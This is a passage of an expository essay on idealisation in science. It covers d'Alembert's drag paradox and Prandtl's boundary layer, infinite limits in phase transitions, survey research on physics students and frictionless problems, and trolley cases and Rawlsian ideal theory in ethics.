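The air that meets the ball head-on stops at a point on the front. The remaining air divides and speeds up around the sides, reaching one and a half times the speed of the stream at the widest part, then slows down and stops at a point on the back. By Bernoulli's principle, p + ½ρv² has the same value everywhere in this flow, where *p* is the pressure, ρ the density and *v* the speed, so the pressure is high where the air is slow. In a stream moving at 30 metres per second, the pressure at the front and back points is about 540 pascals higher than in the distant air, and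 the pressure around the middle is about 675 pascals lower.

A fluid without viscosity can't rub along a surface, so the only force the air exerts on the ball is pressure, which acts at right angles to the surface. The speeds behind the ball mirror those in front, so the pressures do too, and the air pushes the ball forwards exactly as hard as it pushes it backwards.

The result also holds for bodies whose front and back don't match, as an energy argument shows. Suppose a rope pulls a body at a steady speed through still fluid. If there were drag, the rope would do work, and that energy would have to go somewhere. A smooth flow without viscosity can't turn it into heat, and the fluid can't carry it away because the disturbance around the body dies out too quickly with distance. Dipierro and Valdinoci (2022) give a full proof in *Elliptic partial differential equations from an elementary viewpoint*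 and warn that the delicate step is showing that the disturbance fades quickly enough.

### A result that nobody wanted

Leonhard Euler almost reached this conclusion in 1745, in his notes to a German translation of a book on gunnery. *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch, 2008) recounts how he followed a thin channel of fluid past a body and found that the force on the body vanished if the fluid regained its original speed and direction. He thought this might be true of the ether around the planets, but not of air or water. He therefore ended the channel partway along the body, doubting that the fluid behind the body could push it forwards as hard as the full calculation required.

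Jean le Rond d'Alembert noticed in 1749 that a stream would exert no force on a body with matching front and back. He rejected this as contrary to experiment, and avoided it by supposing that the stream joined and left the body at points that didn't match. In 1766 Jean-Charles Borda found the energy argument, imagining a falling weight that pulls a body steadily through a fluid. He calculated that the weight would be zero, and concluded that nobody should apply the conservation of energy to such problems. D'Alembert published the result as a paradox only in 1768, leaving it "to future Geometers to elucidate". His version covered only bodies with matching front and back. Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant gave a general version in 1846 and explained that the paradox arose because the calculation left out the friction of real fluids.

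These men were not idealising in Mäki's sense, since they did not knowingly assume something false. Grimberg and colleagues point out that people at the time blamed the difficulty on inadequate mathematics, and that the idea of viscosity matured only in the nineteenth century. Without a clear idea of viscosity, nobody could ask whether it was negligible. Everyday experience showed that the answer was wrong, but nobody said what was missing for another 78 years.

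### A layer a fifth of a millimetre thick

Saint-Venant's explanation leaves a puzzle, because a tiny amount of friction should cause only a little drag. The German physicist Ludwig Prandtl supplied the missing step in 1904.

A fluid with any viscosity sticks to a solid surface, whereas a fluid with none can slide along the surface but not pass through it. Campolina and Bec (2026), in *Boundary-layer detachment and infinite-Reynolds limit of two-dimensional wall-bounded flows*, describe this mismatch as the main obstacle to understanding what happens as viscosity approaches zero. If the air's viscosity is halved, the air touching the ball is still at rest, while the air a little further out moves at tens of metres per second, so the whole change of speed has to happen within a thin boundary layer. In Prandtl's theory, the layer's thickness is roughly the size of the body divided by the square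 root of the Reynolds number, which for this ball is about 0.2 millimetres.

A toy equation shows why one can't simply delete the viscosity. Let *u* be the speed of a fluid at height *y* above a wall, let ε stand for the viscosity, and suppose that

εu″ + u′ = 0, with u = 0 at y = 0 and u = 1 at y = 1.

(This describes a fluid sliding over a porous wall that sucks some of it in.) For any ε above zero the solution is

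u = (1 − e^(−y/ε)) / (1 − e^(−1/ε)).

When ε is 0.01, the speed climbs from 0 to 0.99 within the first twentieth of the distance and then hardly changes. Setting ε to zero leaves u′ = 0, so the speed must be the same at every height and can't be both 0 at the wall and 1 above it. The deleted term is needed to satisfy both conditions, even though it was negligible almost everywhere. The friction on the wall, which is ε times the slope of *u* there, is almost exactly 1 whether ε is a hundredth or a millionth, because the slope increases in proportion as the viscosity falls.

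In an ordinary boundary layer the slope steepens more slowly, so friction on the surface does fade, in proportion to 1/√Re. The drag on the ball survives because the layer alters the flow around it. Pressure along the surface falls over the front half of the ball, which speeds the air up, and rises again past the widest part. In the frictionless calculation, the air has just enough speed to travel against this rising pressure and come to rest at the back. Air in the boundary layer has already lost some speed to friction, so it stops early and turns back, and the layer lifts off the surface. This leaves a broad, churning wake behind the ball, where the pressure stays too low to balance the high pressure on the front. Most of the drag comes from this imbalance rather than from friction on the surface.

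Outside the boundary layer and the wake, the frictionless theory still works well, and engineers use it to calculate the lift on wings. The lift on each metre of a long wing is ρUΓ, where Γ, the circulation, measures the net flow around the wing. Dipierro and Valdinoci explain that the formula works best if one treats the wing and its boundary layer as a single, slightly thicker body. But Alam (2026), in *World without Viscosity*, points out that air can't start circulating around a wing without viscosity. The frictionless formula therefore gives the right lift only if the engineer supplies a value for Γ that depends on friction.

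### Very little viscosity and none at all

"Viscosity tends to zero" describes a series of fluids, or of situations, in which friction matters less and less but never disappears, while "viscosity is zero" describes one imagined fluid. A physicist who replaces the first description with the second assumes that the results for the series approach the result for the imagined fluid.

Drag is a case where ignoring a very small viscosity may give the wrong answer. To compare bodies of different sizes and speeds, physicists use a drag coefficient, which is the force on a body divided by ½ρU² times its frontal area. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) cites measurements from the 1920s on a disk facing the stream. The disk's coefficient stayed essentially constant while the Reynolds number grew ten-thousandfold, up to about 5 million. If the trend continues, the coefficient tends to a value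 well above zero, although d'Alembert's calculation gives exactly zero for a fluid without viscosity. A ball's coefficient is less steady. It drops from about 0.5 to 0.2 at a Reynolds number near 300,000, when the boundary layer becomes turbulent and stays attached to the surface for longer.

The usual way to reach these high Reynolds numbers is to make the body larger rather than lower the air's viscosity, which is a property of the material. Raising the speed works only until the air starts to compress. Eyink and Goldenfeld suggest thinking of "blue whales and jumbo jets".

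Whether a small viscosity can be ignored can depend on a detail that seems unrelated to it, such as the roughness of a pipe. Johann Nikuradse found that in smooth pipes the friction factor, which is similar to a drag coefficient, falls as the Reynolds number to the power −1/4. It therefore approaches the frictionless value of zero, although the Reynolds number must grow ten-thousandfold to reduce it tenfold. In rough pipes the friction factor levels off above zero, at a higher value in rougher pipes. An engineer who knew only the viscosity could not tell whether friction would become negligible.

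Alam asks what else would change if viscosity really were zero. A raindrop two millimetres wide reaches the ground at about 7 metres per second, but without drag, one falling from two kilometres up would land at about 200 metres per second. Water would shoot from a hairline crack at the foot of a 50-metre dam at 31 metres per second, as fast as from a large opening. Distant traffic would sound louder. Alam also expects water to creep up the sides of a glass and drain over the rim. Liquid helium does this below 2.17 kelvin, when part of it becomes a superfluid with no viscosity.

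Alam's prediction that small meteoroids would reach the ground at full speed is less secure than some of the others. It relies on d'Alembert's result, which assumes constant density, but meteoroids arrive many times faster than sound and compress the air in front of them. Alam acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that compression causes drag even without viscosity. Removing friction therefore wouldn't eliminate a meteoroid's drag.

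The difference between a very large value and an infinite one also matters in the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. Eyink and Goldenfeld consider a version with a ceiling on the number of prey the environment can support. Under any finite ceiling, however high, both populations eventually settle at constant levels, whereas under an infinite one they rise and fall for ever. A higher ceiling makes the swings die out more slowly, so the two models may give similar predictions for years but different ones for the long run. Both models allow fractions of an animal. When modellers count whole animals instead, chance births and deaths keep irregular cycles going even under a finite ceiling.

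### What remains unsettled about drag

Most specialists accept Prandtl's explanation for practical purposes, but the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff wrote in 1950 that blaming neglected viscosity for all the paradoxes of fluid mechanics was "an unwarranted oversimplification", and that the deeper cause was a lack of deductive rigour. He also doubted that the steady flows in these calculations were stable. James Stoker, who reviewed Birkhoff's book, complained that it would give readers the wrong idea of what the subject had achieved. Dipierro and Valdinoci note that Birkhoff revised some of his statements for the second edition.

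Birkhoff had a point about rigour, because mathematicians still can't prove in general what happens to a flow past a solid surface as its viscosity tends to zero. Eyink and Quan (2025), in *Weak-Strong Uniqueness and Extreme Wall Events at High Reynolds Number*, discuss what they call a new d'Alembert paradox. Viscosity resolves the original paradox, that a fluid without viscosity exerts no drag. The new one is that measured drag seems not to vanish as viscosity becomes negligible, although a mathematical argument suggests that it should.

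If a frictionless flow stays smooth, any rougher flow that starts in the same way, satisfies the frictionless equations in a generalised sense and gains no energy must coincide with it. D'Alembert's flow stays smooth for ever. So if real flows approach some frictionless flow as their viscosity falls, it should be d'Alembert's, and the average drag over a long enough period should become arbitrarily small.

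Near solid surfaces, however, the theorem needs an extra condition. Eyink and Quan show that it applies to d'Alembert's flow if the friction at the surface vanishes in the limit. In that case, the drag on a body that starts from rest in perfectly still fluid must also vanish, but perhaps too slowly for experimenters to detect the decline. The published coefficients may also come from fluid that wasn't perfectly still, where small disturbances could grow and keep the drag from vanishing. On this view, d'Alembert's flow is a genuine solution, but nobody sees it because the slightest disturbance destroys it, as it would topple a pencil balanced on its point.

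Alternatively, the friction may persist in some places. The boundary layer would then erupt violently at certain places and moments, and the same starting conditions could lead to either d'Alembert's drag-free flow or a flow with drag. Eyink and Quan find this plausible, but warn that the eruptions might be so small that physicists could no longer treat air as a continuous fluid.

Simulations of vortices near a wall differ on whether the flow approaches the frictionless one as viscosity shrinks. In 2018 Nguyen van yen and colleagues sent a pair of vortices into a flat wall, at Reynolds numbers up to about 123,000. The vortices bounced off, whereas frictionless ones would have slid along the wall, and the rate of energy loss stopped falling with viscosity. Campolina and Bec used two vortices that would stay in place in a frictionless channel. The boundary layer came away from the wall here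 too, but the flow as a whole still approached the frictionless one, with the squared difference shrinking roughly as Re^(−1/2). As the Reynolds number rose, the vortices torn from the wall became more numerous and more intense but seemed to cover less area. Both sets of simulations were two-dimensional and covered a limited time, so neither settles what happens to a ball.

It is also uncertain whether energy loss in flows without walls levels off as viscosity falls, as many physicists have expected. *Extreme flows* (2026) reports that a 2025 re-examination of three-dimensional simulations led to the conjecture that the loss, relative to the speed and size of the flow, keeps slowly declining. To settle the question for drag, Eyink and Quan recommend experiments on large, very smooth bodies that speed up gradually from rest. Engineers needn't wait for the results, because drag is clearly present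 at the Reynolds numbers that balls and aircraft reach.

### Three shapes that grow without limit

Norton uses simple geometry to show how a limit can mislead. He takes the ratio of surface area to volume and compares its limit, as some quantity goes to zero or infinity, with its value in the limit system, the imagined system in which that quantity has reached zero or infinity.

A capsule is a cylinder with half a sphere at each end. If its radius is 1 and the straight part has length *a*, the ratio is

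(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3).

The capsule's ratio is 2.57 when *a* is 1, 2.12 when *a* is 10 and 2.01 when *a* is 100, and it tends to 2 as *a* grows. The limit system, an infinitely long cylinder, also has a ratio of 2, so treating a very long capsule as an infinite cylinder gives nearly the right answer.

For a sphere of radius *r*, the ratio of surface area to volume is 3/*r*, which tends to zero as the sphere grows. Zero is only the limit of these ratios, and no sphere has it as its own ratio. A sphere consists of points at the same distance from a centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart, so an infinite sphere does not exist.

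Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction gives an ellipsoid with half-length *a* and volume 4πa/3. As *a* grows, the surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But in the limit the ellipsoid becomes an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

| Shape | Ratio as it grows | Limit system | Ratio of the limit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | tends to 2 | infinite cylinder | 2 |
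| Sphere | tends to 0 | none | none |
| Ellipsoid | tends to 2.36 | infinite cylinder | 2 |

As a capsule gets longer, its rounded ends make up a smaller share of it, so its ratio of surface area to volume approaches that of a cylinder. An ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, so its narrow parts always account for the same share. Any fixed stretch near its middle looks more like a cylinder as the ellipsoid lengthens, but the ratio depends on the whole shape. Treating a long ellipsoid as a cylinder therefore gives a ratio that is 15% too low, and the error doesn't shrink as the ellipsoid gets longer.

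If the drag on a disk does level off, the frictionless fluid is like the cylinder that replaces the ellipsoid, in that it is a definite system with the wrong value for the property of interest. A physicist can still say that the drag coefficients of large disks are nearly constant. This is an approximation in Norton's sense, and it doesn't require imagining a disk in a frictionless fluid.

### Does boiling need infinitely many molecules?

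Physicists also take limits when they explain phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a substance from its partition function, a sum over all the states that its molecules can be in. For a finite number of molecules, this sum and the properties derived from it change smoothly with temperature. The sudden jumps by which theorists define a phase transition appear only when the number of molecules goes to infinity. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". But a litre of water boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

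*Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, sets out an argument that grew from the philosopher Robert Batterman's 2002 book *The Devil in the Details*, which drew far-reaching conclusions from cases like this. If scientists can explain a phenomenon only by taking an infinite limit, then the theory of finitely many molecules can't explain it alone, and the phenomenon is emergent, meaning that it doesn't reduce to that theory. On this view the idealisation is indispensable, because restoring the true number of molecules would lose the explanation. Fletcher and colleagues list Norton and Jeremy Butterfield among the philosophers who take a more deflationary view.

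Norton replies that the explanation needs only the limit of a property and not an infinite body of water. He illustrates this with the functions

fₙ(x) = (x/L)^(2n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Each curve is smooth. At x = 0.9L, the value is 0.81 when *n* is 1, 0.12 when *n* is 10, and less than a billionth when *n* is 100. At x = 1.1L, the values are 1.21, 6.7 and about 190 million. As *n* grows, the curve approaches a flat floor with vertical walls. No curve has a vertical wall, but when *n* is 10²³ nobody could tell the difference. Butterfield calls this "emergence before the limit", because large finite systems already show the new behaviour for all practical purposes.

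Treating a system as actually infinite can also give the wrong answer. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs. If the row is finite and at rest, it stays at rest. If it is infinite, Newton's laws allow it to start moving spontaneously, because each mass can be moved by the next one and there is no last mass whose motion is left unexplained. Energy then appears without a source. Physicists exclude such solutions by adding conditions, which they choose by looking at how finite systems behave.

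The strongest case that an infinite system is indispensable concerns the critical point, where the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. The same few numbers describe how very different substances behave there. Physicists explain this with renormalisation, in which they group neighbouring molecules into clusters, treat each cluster as a single particle, and repeat. This removes most of the differences between substances. Defenders of Batterman's view say that the procedure depends on an infinite system. Norton answers that each step compares the partition functions of two descriptions of the same system, and that for infinitely many particles these would be zero or infinite, so the comparison would be uninformative. On his account, the infinite system serves only as a limit that finite systems approach.

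Norton's argument is the stronger one for real water. The physicist Michael Fisher noted that experiments on small samples do show the rounding that a finite number of molecules should cause, and a perfectly sharp jump in a real substance would count against atomic theory. The dispute is also partly about definitions, since water in a kettle never undergoes a phase transition if the term requires a true jump. Norton's reply doesn't settle whether physicists could understand why such different substances behave alike without ever using the limit. Butterfield thinks we needn't choose between the two sides. He argues that if emergence means behaviour that is new and robust, a phase transition can be emergent and still follow from the theory of its molecules.

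## What do students learn from physics problems without friction?

Physicists who ignore friction can usually work out how much it matters. Students meet the frictionless plane before they can do that calculation, so they have to trust that friction can be left out. Teachers have good reasons for starting there, but researchers have found that many students are less convinced after a first physics course than before it that physics has much to do with the world around them. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from leaving out friction.

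### Why teachers leave friction out

Suppose a block slides down a slope tilted at 30 degrees. Without friction its acceleration is *g* sin θ, or 4.9 metres per second per second, which takes one force and a little trigonometry to find. With friction it is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ),

where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. The student now has to measure μ or look it up, and must first check that the block moves at all. If μ is 0.2, the acceleration falls to 3.2.

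The frictionless answer is still useful when friction is present. If a student expects a block to accelerate down a 30° slope at 4.9 m/s² but measures 3.2 m/s², they can attribute the difference of 1.7 m/s² to friction and use it to calculate the coefficient of friction, μ. Mäki calls an idealisation used this way a benchmark.

The case for leaving out air resistance is stronger, because drag changes with speed and many beginners don't know the calculus needed to find the motion. *What we talk about when we talk* (2022) gives a more general reason for simplified problems, listing the productive use of assumptions among the lessons of physics problems.

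### A feather in a vacuum

Teachers can also show students the simplified case. In one film, the physicist Brian Cox watches a feather and a bowling ball fall together in a NASA chamber built for testing spacecraft. The chamber normally holds nearly 30 tonnes of air, and the pumps remove all but about 2 grams. *Idealisation*, a chapter of lecture notes on the philosophy of science, points out that this is still enough to ruffle the feather a little. In 1971 the Apollo 15 astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a falcon's feather on the Moon, where a space the size of the NASA chamber would contain about a hundredth of a microgram of gas, some 200 million times less than the pumps leave.

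Students may draw a different lesson from such a demonstration than the teacher intends. Redish, Saul and Steinberg (1998), in *Student Expectations in Introductory Physics*, point out that an instructor who removes friction and air resistance sees a general law that everyday distractions normally hide. A student may conclude that the effect needs elaborate apparatus and doesn't happen in ordinary life. The teacher means the absence of air as a first step, but such a student takes it as what Musgrave calls a domain assumption and thinks the law holds only in vacuum chambers and on the Moon.

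Redish and colleagues suggested this as a possible misunderstanding but did not test it. If they are right, a cheaper demonstration might help. A book and a heavy pencil dropped together in a classroom land at almost the same moment. A flat sheet of paper lands well after the book, but the gap is much smaller once the teacher crumples the paper into a ball. Students can then see the difference shrink as the air matters less. Galileo argued in the same way by comparing how objects fall in mercury, water and air.

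### Do students connect physics with the world?

Redish and colleagues designed the Maryland Physics Expectations Survey (MPEX) to find out what students believe about physics and learning it. Students rate their agreement with 34 statements on a five-point scale. Four of the statements make up the "reality link", which covers whether students think their physics course and their own experience are relevant to each other. An answer counts as favourable if it matches the one experienced physics teachers would like their students to give. More than 1,500 students at six American institutions took the survey at the beginning and end of their first term of mechanics.

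| Institution | Teaching | Students | Favourable before | Favourable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | lectures, some group tutorials | 445 | 61% | 58% |
| University of Minnesota | lectures, group problem-solving | 467 | 72% | 69% |
| Ohio State University | lectures, group problem-solving | 445 | 65% | 54% |
| Dickinson College | workshops, no lectures | 115 | 76% | 72% |
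| Small liberal arts university | workshops, no lectures | 12 | 71% | 52% |
| Two-year college | lectures | 44 | 69% | 58% |

All six scores fell, although several of the falls could be due to chance. The researchers treat a shift of about five points as significant at the large universities and about ten at Dickinson, and the smallest classes would need an even larger shift. By that standard, only Ohio State's fall is clearly significant. But if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six falling would have been only 1 in 64. The physics education research group behind the survey later reported on more than 3,000 students at over a dozen colleges and again identified the relation of physics to reality as a problem (University of Maryland PERG, 2001).

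In interviews, many students said they believed the laws of physics govern the world but saw no need to consider this in class. Redish and colleagues imagine a student who calculates that a high jumper leaves the ground at 8,000 metres per second and sees nothing wrong with the answer. Even members of the American physics olympiad team gave favourable answers only 64% of the time, apparently because some of them associated physics with cosmology and relativity rather than with their own lives.

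*A new instrument for measuring student beliefs about physics and learning physics* (Adams, Perkins and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar decline on a different survey, the Colorado Learning Attitudes about Science Survey (CLASS). Among 397 students in a first-semester course, favourable answers about real-world connections fell from 72% to 65%. The students made 58% of the possible improvement on a test of force and motion, so the course had taught the physics well. Adams and colleagues say such results are typical of first-semester courses, with or without traditional lectures, unless the instructor pays attention to students' beliefs.

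They also followed 41 students through a full year with the same instructor. The real-world score dropped from 76% to 53% in the first semester, was 63% after the five-week winter break, and reached 68% by the end of the second semester. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but part of the decline seems to have reversed over the break, when they weren't being taught physics.

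### Is the frictionless plane to blame?

Neither survey compared a course that leaves out friction with an otherwise similar one that includes it, so they can't show that leaving it out makes students lose interest. The workload, the exams or the size of the class may also contribute. Adams and colleagues gave a version of their survey to chemistry students, and the preliminary results were as bad as in physics or worse. Chemistry students also learn idealisations, such as the ideal gas, but they don't spend a semester on frictionless planes.

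Lecturing doesn't fully explain the decline either. Scores fell in the Maryland group's workshop courses, which had no lectures, and rose in at least one large lecture course. *Reinventing College Physics for Biologists* (2008) describes how teachers redesigned that course around how students think about scientific knowledge. Favourable answers about reality rose from 66% to 73% among 146 students, whereas a typical introductory course lowers them by 10 to 20%.

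*Operationalizing relevance in physics education* (2018) collects other exceptions. In a study of 441 students, real-world scores fell after traditional lectures but generally rose with Peer Instruction, in which students discuss conceptual questions with each other in class. They also rose with Modeling Instruction, in which students build models of physical situations and test them by experiment, first in two classes of 22 and 23 students and then in a sample of 221. *Extending positive C-LASS results across multiple instructors and multiple classes* (2013) found that the improvement in attitudes didn't depend on one gifted teacher.

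Modeling Instruction is the most informative of these exceptions because its students still work with simplified models, yet their scores did not fall. This suggests that simplification alone does not make students see physics as disconnected from the real world. It may matter more whether students help decide what to leave out.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2014), in *How physics instruction impacts students' beliefs about learning physics*, combined 24 studies that used either survey. Overall scores, which cover much more than real-world connections, rose by 9.3 points in courses that focused on building models and fell by 3.7 in ordinary ones. But none of the model-building courses was large, and many were for future primary school teachers, so Madsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the teaching method, the class size or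 the kind of student made the difference.

Chatzikyriakidou, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *A critical review of pre-post surveys designed to measure student epistemology*, describe the same general pattern and recommend using such surveys to find leads to investigate by other means. One reason for caution is that students are reporting on themselves. Madsen and colleagues point out that a student may sincerely claim to consider what a reasonable answer would be but never do it.

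### When nobody says what to ignore

Students who are told to ignore friction in an exam question don't have to decide for themselves whether it matters. In *The importance of learning to make assumptions*, Fortus (2008) filmed people with at least a bachelor's degree in physics thinking aloud as they solved three well-defined problems and one real-world problem. The real-world problem used the same physics, but participants had to make their own assumptions. This was the hardest step for everyone, and only those who had made such assumptions before solved the problem.

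*Investigating how students collaborate to generate physics problems through structured tasks* (2020) explains that Fortus meant two kinds of assumption: which variables and principles matter, and how large the quantities are. A student who is asked how long a dropped ball takes to fall from a church tower must both decide whether to include air resistance and estimate the tower's height. A student could solve hundreds of textbook problems without doing either.

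This evidence is more relevant to idealised problems than the attitude surveys are, because it separates the skill of simplifying a problem from that of solving one already simplified. It shows that a physics degree doesn't guarantee that someone can simplify a problem. It is less clear that practice produces the skill, since the people with experience of making assumptions may have differed from the others in other ways.

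*Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, reviews studies in which children answered arithmetic word problems that look routine but aren't. In one problem, Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from it, and the children must say how far apart they live. The answer could be anything from 9 to 25 kilometres, depending on where the houses are. Another problem, which the Colorado Department of Education reproduces, involves pouring a jug of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit and a jug at 40 into one container. A child who adds the numbers gets 120 degrees, which is hotter than either jug.

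In 1994 Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure gave ten such problems to Flemish children aged 10 and 11. They counted a response as realistic if the answer or a comment beside it showed any sign of the difficulty. Only 17% of responses met this standard. Two of the problems accounted for most of the realistic responses, and the average for the other eight was about 8%. Researchers have obtained similar results in Northern Ireland, Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Venezuela.

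The children knew the relevant facts. One 13-year-old told an interviewer that she was well aware of them but would "never think to include them in a math problem". Warning children that some of the problems were tricky or unsolvable made little difference, but changing the setting helped much more. In one problem, 328 people are travelling in buses that seat 40. Division gives 8.2 buses, so the group needs nine. On a written test, 2 out of 20 children gave a realistic answer. When children had to telephone and order minivans for a party, 16 out of 20 did.

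De Corte and colleagues think children ignore the real world because of the narrow range of problems they meet and how teachers treat those problems, though they admit direct evidence is scarce. The indirect evidence includes a study of 332 student teachers, who marked unrealistic answers as correct more often (56%) than realistic ones (47%). Children who ignore the real world may therefore be giving the answers that earn marks.

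None of this shows that frictionless problems have the same effect on physics students. Nobody had told the children to leave anything out, whereas a physics teacher who says "ignore friction" at least mentions friction. But the warning studies give some reason to doubt that mentioning it is enough.

### Getting students to question their assumptions

Verschaffel and De Corte, in *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School*, tried to change the habit. They taught a class of fifth-graders five units of about two and a half hours each. The children treated word problems as modelling exercises and discussed the assumptions behind them, while two other classes followed the usual curriculum. De Corte and colleagues judge from tests before and after the lessons that the teaching made the children's approach more realistic, and they report that a German replication was similarly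 promising. The lessons also introduced new problems, group work and new rules about what counts as a good answer, so the improvement can't be attributed to attention to assumptions alone.

Asking university physics students to list their assumptions isn't enough to get them to justify those assumptions. *Investigating the Design-Science Connection* (2024) looked at reports from an introductory laboratory project whose instructions required a discussion of assumptions and approximations. Some teams wrote that they had assumed "no friction at launch" or a constant drag coefficient, but no team discussed its reasons.

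Martinuk and Ives (2011), in *Do Prescribed Prompts Prime Sensemaking During Group Problem Solving?*, recorded six groups of students working through a six-step worksheet. Only the step in which students had to identify assumptions led every group to discuss what was physically happening. This discussion took up only 13% of the time on that step, compared with 38% in the best stretch of work the researchers could find. It took up 5% of the time on the final step, in which students had to check their answer and make sense of it. Martinuk and Ives think the assumptions step did better because nobody can complete it without comparing the formal physics with everyday experience.

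When the teacher asks about assumptions may also matter. Sirnoorkar and Laverty (2023), in *Analyzing students' assumptions to varying degree of prompting during problem solving*, found that students seldom stated assumptions unless asked. Students asked at the start treated it as a separate chore. When the researchers instead asked at the end whether the solution was valid in light of the assumptions, students named ones that their solution depended on and explained what would follow if these failed, which is how a physicist begins to check an assumption. The findings are preliminary and concern what students write when prompted, so they don't show that the same students would choose better assumptions next time.

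Some courses routinely have students examine their assumptions. *Rediscovering Practice and Inquiry in Academic Education* (2022) describes a course in which students keep a running list of assumptions in a section of their notes and discuss with each other how plausible these are. *Applying a STEM Ways of Thinking Framework* (2025) sets out a marking scheme for physics problems that students write themselves. It requires them to justify their choice of model, such as treating an object as a point, and to distinguish assumptions (that a vehicle travels far below the speed of light) from approximations (that *g* is 9.8). Both approaches give students practice at the step that Fortus found hardest for people with physics degrees.

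Students may keep their old problem-solving habits even when they work on problems with more realistic settings. *Impact of Context-Rich, Multifaceted Problems on Students' Attitudes Towards Problem-Solving* (2008) followed students through a semester of such problems. At the start, over half of them described solving a problem as searching for an equation that fits. By the end, more of them mentioned broader strategies, such as drawing diagrams, but some still searched for equations, possibly because this still worked on many of their exercises.

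## Is an idealised case in ethics like a frictionless plane?

Moral philosophers also simplify their problems, and some defend this by pointing to physics. In the method of cases, a philosopher invents a short story, such as one about a runaway trolley, and asks what a person in it may do. In ideal theory, which John Rawls made famous, a philosopher describes a society in which everybody acts justly and asks what its rules would be. Philosophers know that real drivers and societies are not like this. But a physicist who leaves out friction can check the result by measuring a real block, and it is harder to say what a philosopher could measure.

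### The trolley and its stipulations

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in an essay on abortion. The driver of a runaway trolley, or tram, can steer it onto either of two tracks. Five people are working on one track and one person on the other, and anyone on the track the driver takes is bound to die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. She wanted to know why it seems permissible for the driver to steer towards the one person but wrong for the judge to have the man executed, when each act would result in one death instead of five.

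To raise this question on its own, a philosopher has to stipulate a good deal about the case. The driver knows exactly who will die on each track. The brakes can't be repaired, shouting is useless and the trolley won't come off the rails. The workers are all strangers to the driver, none of them is at fault for being there, and nobody will hold an inquiry afterwards.

The story leaves out other details, such as the workers' names. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, points out that every description of a situation is less detailed than the situation itself, and that the choice of details suggests to readers which ones matter. The driver's certainty is different, because no real driver has it. It is true in the story because the author says so, and is false only when someone uses the story as a model of a real driver, or of a hospital that is short of beds. In Norton's terms,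 the trolley is a second system, and whether it is a good stand-in depends on the situation it represents.

An idealised case in ethics often doesn't need to represent real cases in the way a frictionless plane represents real surfaces, because it can serve as a counterexample. Suppose someone holds that it is always wrong to do what will certainly kill an innocent person. This principle covers runaway trolleys, so if the driver may steer towards one person to save five, the principle is false, however rare such accidents are. The philosophers Stoner and Swartwood, replying to a critic of the trolley method, concentrate on this use of invented cases as counterexamples to particular beliefs.

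A positive conclusion requires a further assumption. Going through the trolley case yields only the judgement that the driver may steer. As Brun explains, to conclude from this that numbers count morally, one must also assume that the difference in numbers is what makes steering permissible, and the case alone can't establish that.

### Changing one thing at a time

Philosophers look for the reason for a moral verdict by comparing two stories that differ in only one factor, as an experimenter changes one variable at a time. If the verdicts differ, that factor apparently matters.

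Foot's explanation was that the driver must choose between killing five people and killing one, while the judge must choose between killing one and failing to save five. Judith Jarvis Thomson tested this by replacing the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. The bystander kills nobody by doing nothing, so on Foot's account he shouldn't turn the trolley. In 1985 Thomson thought he may. By contrast, she thought that someone on a footbridge may not push a large man in front of the trolley, even if that is the only way to stop it.

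The switch and the footbridge differ in several ways, however. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. The person on the footbridge also touches the victim, and moves him rather than the trolley. Thomson therefore described another case, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that they survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. She thought that the extra track made no moral difference and that the bystander may still turn the trolley. If she was right, the need for the victim's body can't by itself explain why pushing the man is wrong.

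Changing one detail of a story while keeping the rest fixed is like dropping a feather and a coin in air and then again after pumping the air out. If the feather lands sooner when only the air has changed, then air affects how feathers fall. A change in a reader's verdict is harder to interpret, because either the detail matters morally or the reader was wrong to be swayed by it. Brun mentions research in which skin colour influenced people's judgements even though they firmly believed it was morally irrelevant. He asks whether such an effect discredits the judgements or only shows that the case was badly designed. Either way, we dismiss the effect because we already believe that skin colour is irrelevant, and that belief did not come from the experiment.

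In an online argument about trolley problems, one commenter defended them as simplified settings for studying a single variable, like physics without friction. Another answered that ignoring friction makes physics less confusing, but simplifying ethics in the same way makes it more confusing. The reply was that physicists understand their subject well enough to know what they can ignore, and moral philosophers do not. That is a fair description of physicists studying a falling ball today, but not of d'Alembert, who left out viscosity in the eighteenth century without a clear idea of what it was. Physicists learned what they could ignore partly by ignoring the wrong things and getting answers that were plainly false. Moral philosophers have a harder time learning this way, because they need to know which details matter before they can safely drop any, and they invented the cases to find that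 out.

### A society in which everyone complies

Rawls idealised on a larger scale. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would occupy in it, a situation he called the original position. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off and everyone had a fair chance at the better positions.

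Rawls based what he called ideal theory on two assumptions, full compliance and favourable circumstances. The second means roughly that the society isn't too poor or disorganised to keep just institutions going. He left the treatment of injustice, including punishment and resistance to unjust governments, to a separate part of the theory, and wrote that his main concern was the ideal part.

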